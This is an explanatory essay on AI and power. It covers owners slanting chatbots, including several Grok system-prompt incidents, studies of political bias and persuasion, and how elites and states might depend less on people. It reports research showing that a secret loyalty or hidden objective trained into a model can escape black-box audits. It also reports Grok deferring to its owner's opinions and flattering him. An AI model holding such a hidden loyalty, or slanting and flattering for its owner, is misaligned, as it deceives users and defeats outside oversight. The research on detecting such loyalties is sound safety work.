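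The reply is that these laws mostly do not apply to start-ups. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only developers that can pay for an enormous training run. Another of Wei's interviewees said that regulatory barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the price of the computers already keeps newcomers out. Most of the 17 experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed its effects on competition. OpenAI's president and some of the industry's richest investors are paying to defeat such rules, which also counts against the charge. If safety laws protected the leading companies as a group, these donors would be working against their own interests.

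A fixed threshold can catch smaller developers later, though, because computing power gets cheaper every year. Lawmakers can raise the threshold or tie it to what a model can do. If a company opposed every such change, that would be better evidence for its critics than its donations are.

Both camps are interest groups with private reasons for their positions. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups whose costs would be lower under light regulation, and Public First's donors include people whose company markets itself as the careful AI company. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, a policy is captured only if it also harms the public, so judging a bill requires reading its contents as well as knowing its backers' motives. Wei and colleagues also note that some companies that complain of regulatory capture seem to be serving their own interests by doing so.

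Groups outside the AI industry also have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, all of which have experienced lobbies. These groups could press a central AI regulator to keep AI out of their fields, even where it would give patients or clients cheaper and better service.

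## How an owner's aims can be built into an AI system

A company that makes a chatbot can influence people's opinions without paying a lobbyist or a super PAC, because it has considerable control over the answers its users read. Owners have changed those answers to suit their own views, some of them publicly. There is much less evidence that these changes have had a lasting effect on many people's opinions.

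### Where a developer shapes the answers

Developers first choose the text a model learns from. A model trained mostly on Chinese newspapers will pick up different assumptions from one trained mostly on American newspapers, even if nobody planned it. Outsiders can see little of this choice because the leading developers publish few details of their training data.

The next step is training on ratings. Human raters, or an AI system that stands in for them, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. A slight lean among the raters can become a strong lean in the model. In a standard method, developers turn the raters' choices into a score *r* for each answer, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

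P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores and a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If raters prefer the left-leaning answer of a pair 60 per cent of the time, the scores differ by about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a value researchers often use, a model that began with even odds would give the left-leaning answer about 98 per cent of the time. Real training is messier, but a company could unintentionally get a one-sided model from fairly balanced raters. Outsiders rarely see the ratings or the guidelines that raters follow.

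Some developers write a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public, so anyone can object to a rule or notice when a company changes it. Publishing a specification, which some people propose as a safeguard, doesn't prove that the company trained the model to follow it.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. An employee can rewrite it in minutes, without retraining the model, and change the answers that millions of people get. It is the easiest of these tools for outsiders to inspect, because some companies publish their prompts and users can often get a model to repeat them.

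A developer also decides who may use which version of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep some hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons. A developer could use the same control to stop a model from arguing for certain political positions, or to give one party's campaign a better model than its rival gets. Outsiders can test what a public model refuses to do, but not versions they can't access.

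### Grok and its owner

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into his social network, X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and changed the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved. The company removed the instruction, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working because users could see the prompts and had found the problem.

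He was partly right, but the prompt did not explain everything. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company may have altered the model itself, but outsiders could not check this.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about a dog picture and a baseball player. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same theory. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI also said that whoever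 made the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

The next day, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. In response, xAI began to publish its prompts and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

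Two unauthorised changes in three months, both of which suited the owner, cast some doubt on xAI's explanation. But the May change was too clumsy to look like a planned campaign, and no public evidence shows that Musk ordered either one. If the explanation is true, it is still worrying that a single employee could change the political content of a major chatbot in the middle of the night.

Musk's later interventions were public. In June 2025, a user complained about Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By early July, Grok had new instructions to assume that some media information was biased, as Fortune (2025) reported, and to give "politically incorrect" answers where it had evidence for them. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The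 company apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, but restored it within days.

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which is Musk's view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

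To measure the effect of these edits, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under each of its old system prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The prompts therefore explain much of the public version's slant, but Musk could not use them to move every answer the way he wanted.

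That same month, users found that Grok 4, then new, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel", as Willison (2025) shows in *Grok*. When reporters from the news agency AFP asked whether humans should colonise Mars, it gave Musk's opinion as the main answer, according to SpaceDaily.

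Nothing in the system prompt told the model to do this, and Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. He guessed that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and inferred that Musk's views were a guide to its own. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, it ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides.

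The company gave much the same explanation. It added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and said it was also working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If Willison and xAI are right, an owner's opinions can enter a model's answers without anyone putting them there.

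Four months later, Grok was telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had phrased their questions to provoke such answers, and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

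The public knows about most of these cases because they involved the prompt or produced absurd answers, and because Musk announces his plans on X. An owner who said less in public and influenced the system through training data and ratings would leave far less evidence.

### Do models share their makers' politics?

Grok is one product with an unusually outspoken owner. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East. Models give unstable answers when asked directly for their political opinions, so the researchers asked each one to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how the writer seemed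 to feel about the person, from "very negative" (0) to "very positive" (1).

They also tagged the people with 61 political labels, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each label. If one country's models give environmentalists an average of 0.70 and the average across all countries is 0.62, those models score +0.08 on environmentalism, minus any amount by which they rate everybody more highly. The method shows that groups of models differ from one another, but not that any group departs from a neutral position. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral position exists.

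The largest differences were between regions. American models answering in English gave much more positive answers about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which gave more positive answers about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model's answers also varied with the language of the question, which suggests that some of the slant comes from the available text and not from a company's decisions.

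Differences between companies in the same country matched their owners' politics less closely. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive views, and Grok was at the other end, preferring national sovereignty. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were close to Grok, and few people would say those companies share Musk's politics. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to the West than Baidu's. Buyl and colleagues think this may be because Alibaba wants to compete internationally while Baidu sells mainly to Chinese customers, which would be a commercial reason rather than an ideological one.

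The study used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times, and included far more Western figures than African ones. It also did not investigate the causes of national slants. A slant could come from government censorship, local raters or the local internet, and each would mean that different people have influence over the model.

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to newer models and asked for answers of 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

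| Developer or model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok and the chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, both leaned left on average despite their owners' right-wing politics, so models do not simply copy their owners. Grok still gave far more right-leaning answers than any other model, so Musk's efforts may have partly offset a leftward pull from the training. Gemini, the most progressive American model in 2024, was the most balanced in this test. The two tests measure different things, which may explain the change, but Google may also have changed the model.

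A test published shortly before the 2026 midterms seems to contradict the Post's result for Grok. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

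Both models could search the web, which may explain much of the difference from the Post's result. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers, and posts from X in 41 per cent. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers switched off web access. Whoever decides which sites a model searches therefore has another way to influence its answers. The researchers also found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that users could not see, but their effect on the answers is unclear.

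OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, and that ChatGPT itself refuses to tell people how to vote. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh said that simple rewording got the consumer chatbots to answer, mostly with the same picks. Even so, a preference that appears only when someone insists on a candidate's name is weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations. GPT's picks also don't obviously serve OpenAI's leaders, since the company's president was funding a network that supports candidates of both parties.

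### How far a slanted answer moves people

A slanted assistant can affect opinions even when nobody asks it about politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text either for or against social media. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph supporting the position its suggestions favoured. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had also moved towards that position, and most had not noticed that the assistant was biased. The assistant used GPT-3, which is very weak by today's standards.

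Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues later had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from deliberately biased chatbots. After a few exchanges, members of both parties tended to move towards the chatbot's side, as Fisher says in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026).

Other experiments have compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders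 included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a bonus of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
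| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won because they wrote more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. An owner willing to spread falsehoods would therefore lose little by doing so.

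In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions then faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a measurable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

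Only 8 per cent of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, according to Pew Research Center figures that Сизов cites. If all of them had a conversation as persuasive as the ones in the experiment, and every chatbot pushed the same way, the average shift across the public would be roughly one point (0.08 × 12.9) immediately afterwards and about 0.15 points months later. These points measure agreement rather than votes, and a chatbot with a mild slant would persuade less than one instructed to persuade. But people can also pick up views while asking about other things, and those who talk to a chatbot every day may be persuaded again before the earlier effect fades.

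Rival messages weaken the effect further. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) gave people arguments from one or both sides of issues such as limits on urban growth. Arguments from one side moved opinion, but equally strong arguments from both sides tended to cancel out. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, where voters hear from both parties, and estimated an average persuasive effect of zero. But none of these studies tested chatbots, and rival messages can cancel out only if the same person hears both. If people who use only Grok move right and people who use only ChatGPT move left, the national average could stay the same while the two groups' opinions move further apart.

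Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence even if everyone had the same access to persuasive AI, because a developer decides which positions its models will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Both effects depend on AI reaching people outside a paid study, and few people would spend 14 minutes arguing with an AI without being paid.

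### What elites would do with cheap persuasion

Kunievsky (2025) argues in *Polarization by Design* that a powerful elite might prefer an evenly divided public to one that agrees with it.

In his model, an elite wants one of two policies, and events can change which one it prefers. It gains *H* from getting its way, but it needs the support of at least half the public. Moving a share *x* of the public from one side to the other costs *c(x)*, and each extra person costs more to move than the last. An elite that cares only about the present will pay for a majority if it has to move a share of at most Δ, where c(Δ) = H.

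Suppose the cost is *k·x²* and *H* is 1, so that Δ = 1/√k. If *k* is 25, Δ is 0.2. An elite with 30 per cent support would pay to win over the further 20 per cent of the public it needs. An elite with 25 per cent support would give up, because the cost would be 25 × 0.25², or about 1.56, which is more than *H*. If AI cut *k* to 4, Δ would be 0.5, and the elite could afford to win the support it needs even if it started with none.

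If 80 per cent of the public support the first policy and events make the elite want the second, the elite would have to move 30 per cent of the public at a cost of 2.25, which is more than the policy is worth. If the public were evenly split, the elite could switch policies for almost nothing. An elite that looks ahead therefore has a reason to keep the public divided. Kunievsky proves that whenever a single elite shifts public opinion in this model, the shift is towards an even split, and it happens faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

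Competition can reverse the result. Suppose two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An even split is risky for whoever is in office, because the rival can easily overturn the majority. With *k* at 25, the elite in office may prefer to push support to 70 per cent, where the rival no longer finds it worth winning back. But if *k* falls below 4, no majority is large enough to deter the rival, and in Kunievsky's simulations both elites return to dividing the public when persuasion is this easy.

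The model is purely theoretical. In it, "polarisation" means only that opinion is evenly split, which is possible in a society where people get along well. The model also assumes that opinion stays where an elite leaves it, but in Hackenburg's experiments about six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared within ten months. An elite that had to keep persuading people of the same things would have less reason to shape their opinions in advance. Kunievsky does not specify whether the elite is selfish or public-spirited, but in his model a well-meaning government would have the same reason to keep its citizens divided.

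### Commercial slant, open political slant and secret loyalty

Many companies use their products to favour themselves. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping service an illegal advantage in its search results. A chatbot that recommends its maker's products has the same ordinary commercial slant. This slant may cost customers money, but rivals and regulators can often detect it by comparing answers.

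Political slant is open when a developer admits that its model takes a side or publishes the instructions that make it do so. Newspapers have had open political views for centuries, and readers who dislike them can buy another paper. Much of the political slant found in tests of chatbots doesn't fit this definition well, because the companies say they don't want it.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to advance one party's interests while appearing to serve others. Such a system could be fair and helpful in nearly every conversation and act for its hidden beneficiary only when it mattered, so ordinary tests of political slant would probably miss it. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump came closest in purpose, since it protected particular people without users being told. But it was not a secret loyalty in the full sense, because anyone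 could read the prompt that contained it, and users quickly found it. Grok's searches for Musk's posts were not one either, because they appeared in the reasoning that Grok showed its users.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small test models with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician and checked whether audits could find it. Auditors who could only question a model and study its answers could hardly tell it from an ordinary one unless they knew whom it served. Knowing the beneficiary helped, but the detection rate stayed low. Checking the training data worked better, although it became less precise when the telltale examples made up less of the data.

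Wider access also helped in an earlier experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim, though not a loyalty to anyone, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed.

Both studies used models that researchers had built for the purpose, so they can't show how common secret loyalties are. No public evidence shows that any commercial model has one, but that is only weak reassurance if outside audits miss most of them. The developer's own staff are best placed to look. They might catch a loyalty that a colleague or a foreign spy had planted, but not one that the company's leaders wanted and could order them to ignore. Such a loyalty would be most dangerous in the systems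 that armies and governments rely on, where it could help someone seize power.

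## What happens when those in power need fewer people

An elite has to win people over only if it needs something from them. Rulers have always needed workers to produce wealth, taxpayers to hand over part of it, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. Ordinary people get much of their power from being able to refuse or do the job badly. If AI systems could do the same work, refusing would achieve much less. Judging by wages and employment, AI is still a long way from replacing people on that scale.

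### Why rulers share power

States needed literate workers for productive economies and willing soldiers for large armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence helped to produce public education and wider political rights. It adds that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage similarly found that countries that fought the world wars with mass armies raised taxes on the rich far more than countries that did not.

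Rulers had other motives for funding schools. Agustina Paglayan (2022) found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach children to obey. A ruler with that aim might keep paying for schools long after machines had replaced the workers.

Companies depend on people in the same way. OpenAI's staff could force Sam Altman's return in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems did most of the research, a threat to resign would have less effect.

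### Selectorate theory

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow use two quantities to explain how leaders treat their people. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the coalition is very roughly half of it. In a military dictatorship, the coalition may be a few dozen officers.

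Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. He can build a water system that is worth $500 to every citizen, or he can divide the money among his coalition. A coalition of 1,000 people would get $100,000 each and prefer the cash. A coalition of a million would get $100 each and prefer the water. The choice changes where

100,000,000 / W = 500, which means W = 200,000.

Below that size, the ruler keeps his job by buying private rewards for his supporters, but above it he does better with public goods, which everyone can use.

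The size of the selectorate matters because supporters who help to overthrow a ruler may not get a place in the next ruler's coalition. In a simple version of the model, their chance of getting one is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters out of a selectorate of ten million, a disloyal supporter's chance is one in 10,000. Supporters will therefore stay loyal for a fairly small payment, and the ruler can keep more for himself. If the ruler needs half the selectorate, the chance is one in two and loyalty costs much more.

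Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that governments with larger coalitions provided more public goods. But they measured coalition size with a rough index of how countries choose their leaders. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) objected that the tests did not properly separate coalition size from other features of democracy, and that many of the results disappeared once they corrected this. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors then ran new tests and said the theory had survived.

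AI could shrink the coalition in an autocracy, because the essential supporters are often people who do work for the ruler, such as generals and police chiefs. The theory gives less reason for alarm about democracies, because a candidate needs as many votes after automation as before, as long as elections still decide who governs.

### What a selfish ruler would pay for

Imagine a ruler who cares only about his own revenue and takes 30 per cent of everything his subjects produce. If he spends one unit of money on schooling and it raises workers' output by 5 units, he gets back 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units. He pays for the schools, although he cares about none of the pupils. If automation cuts the gain to 2 units, he gets back only 0.6 and stops paying. With a tax rate *t* and a gain in output *g*, he pays only if

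t · g > 1.

At a tax rate of 30 per cent, *g* has to be above 3.3 for the ruler to recover the cost of schooling. Society benefits whenever *g* is above 1, so if *g* falls to 2, the ruler abandons schools that would still produce twice what they cost.

The example assumes that automation makes schooling less valuable. If AI tools instead made educated workers more productive and raised the gain to 8, the ruler would get back 2.4 units and want more schools. Income from AI would not by itself turn him against schools, because he could still profit from one that returned 1.5 units. He might neglect that school if his budget were limited and a data centre returned more.

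### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that states and companies will lose their reasons to invest in people once AI can replace most human labour. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. After automation, states would depend on taxes from AI companies, which would earn their money by selling machine labour to everyone else. A common objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that demand for human teachers would not help if nobody had a reason to fund the schools.

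The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments or poorer citizens than one would expect. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from such resources rather than from taxing its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its economy, army and civil service.

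The best-known statistical evidence for the political side of the resource curse comes from Michael Ross (2001). Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries that relied more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic. However, these countries also differ from others in many other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that growing resource dependence made them less democratic.

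Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Before then, much of the oil money had gone abroad. If they are right, who collects the income from AI matters a great deal. At present private companies collect most of it, so a government would have to tax them heavily or take them over before it could live on AI as Saudi Arabia lives on oil.

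The economic side is also disputed. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008) pointed out that many studies measure resource exports as a share of the economy. A badly governed country may have few other industries, so it can look dependent on oil even if oil did not cause its problems.

Drago and Laine cite a comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of such states provide generous welfare when a credible threat of revolt gives them a reason to buy people off. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he came to power. If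 this explanation is right, Oman's example may not hold in future, because AI surveillance could remove the threat of revolt.

Norway had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil. It saved much of the oil income in a public fund that was worth over $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote. A study they cite, by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided this.

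Norway may be the better comparison for the United States and Europe, since they would enter an age of automated labour as democracies. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so Norway still needs its people to work. Its success does not show how a democracy would behave if it did not need its people's labour.

### Losing influence without a plot

Drago and Laine describe powerful organisations that follow their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody wanted this.

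Suppose a firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system is quicker than its managers. A rival that keeps its managers loses business and eventually switches to AI too. Governments automate their offices and armies to save money and to keep up with other states. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but together they leave workers with less to spend, make strikes less damaging, and leave fewer officials in a position to refuse an order.

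Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem to the government. Governments now depend on citizens for taxes, but under this plan citizens would depend on the government for their living while it no longer needed their money. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people could easily miss their loss of influence, because they might be getting richer at the same time.

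*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, accepts that power could pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But it doubts that they would then lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned. The heads of leading AI companies and states would have strong reasons to notice if they were losing control, and they could use obedient AI systems to regain it.

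Defenders of the paper answer that a government's AI systems might serve the institution rather than the person at the top, just as British officials act in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. Sceptics reply that English kings noticed they were losing power, since it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution. The two sides disagree about the people at the top, but both think everyone else could lose influence, which would be enough for elite control.

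Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who organise and fight back. How people interpret a threat can also matter more than the threat itself, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The votes against data centres in 2026 fit his view better than the picture of a passive public. But conflict does not always favour the public, and a frightened elite might automate its police sooner.

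Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely any of this is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI might bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

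In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) give the best evidence that AI already helps a government control its people. They collected 9,267 reported cases of political unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and searched about three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below China's provinces, over time.

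Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police can't control. In simplified form, they estimated that

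unrest = 0.92 · w − 0.23 · w · a + other factors.

In a prefecture where the local police had already bought an average amount of facial recognition technology, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest increases unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more than average, the same change in weather increases unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less.

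They ran the same test on other purchases to see whether facial recognition itself was responsible:

| What the prefecture had bought | Effect on weather-related unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | About a quarter less |
| Police facial recognition together with high-resolution cameras | More than half less |
| Cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies | No clear effect |

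The comparison with other public bodies makes it less likely that the result is explained by the prefectures being richer or better governed. But the statistical evidence for the main result is only moderately strong, and the study counts only unrest that reached the news. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

The study also supports the idea that AI reduces the need for people. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. But these departments still had many officers who could refuse an order.

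AI companies also gained. Firms whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of 49 per cent, and some were for commercial customers. An autocracy's demand for control can therefore fund better AI, and it gives private companies a financial interest in repression.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. The buyers' institutions tended to get worse at the same time, but the purchases may not have caused the decline.

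Xu Xu (2021) found that local governments in Chinese counties with more digital surveillance spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Selectorate theory would predict this, because a government that can pick out its opponents has less need to keep the whole population content.

### Wages and jobs today

If machines were replacing people on a large scale, labour's share of income should fall sharply. Kulveit and colleagues write that the US share has been around 60 per cent for more than a century. A different official US measure, covering non-farm businesses, fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at 52.4 per cent in 2024, only 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004.

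AI cannot explain most of the decline in labor's share of American income, because much of it took place before 2012. Economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable large companies. In the feared case, labor's share would approach zero, which would take about another 150 years in the United States at the average pace since 2000.

The evidence on jobs is similar. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use American payroll records to compare workers by age and by how much AI affects their occupations. In their August 2026 update, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.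 Their data end in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks on their own.

Governments also still depend on workers for money. In 2022, personal income taxes and social security contributions provided nearly half of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while corporate taxes provided about 11.5 per cent. Drago and Laine suggest watching these proportions, because a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would resemble Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

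The feared case is very far away by any of these measures, but the figures can't show that it will stay that way. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse before automation is complete. If this model is right, good wages are weak evidence that a collapse isn't coming.

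### Votes, shares and cheap tools

Pensioners are a problem for the theory that states neglect people they don't need. Most no longer work, yet Social Security and Medicare, the main US programmes for older people, account for about a third of federal spending. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. But pensioners also have working relatives, and many paid into the system for decades. A whole population without work would have to rely much more on its votes.

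Voting also changes which public spending benefits those in power. Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson (1996) showed that a majority that governs itself has a larger stake in the economy than a ruler who only taxes it. The school that the ruler abandoned produces 2 units of output for each unit it costs. If the majority earns 60 per cent of all income and sets a 30 per cent tax for its own benefit, it receives 0.6 units in tax and 60 per cent of the remaining 1.4 units, or 0.84. The total of 1.44 units exceeds the 1 unit spent, so even a selfish majority would pay for the school.

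Votes protect people only if the winners of elections can enforce their decisions, which would be harder against someone with an army of obedient machines. Votes also count only within a country, so if American companies automated jobs in Kenya or the Philippines, the workers there could not vote to tax the profits in the United States.

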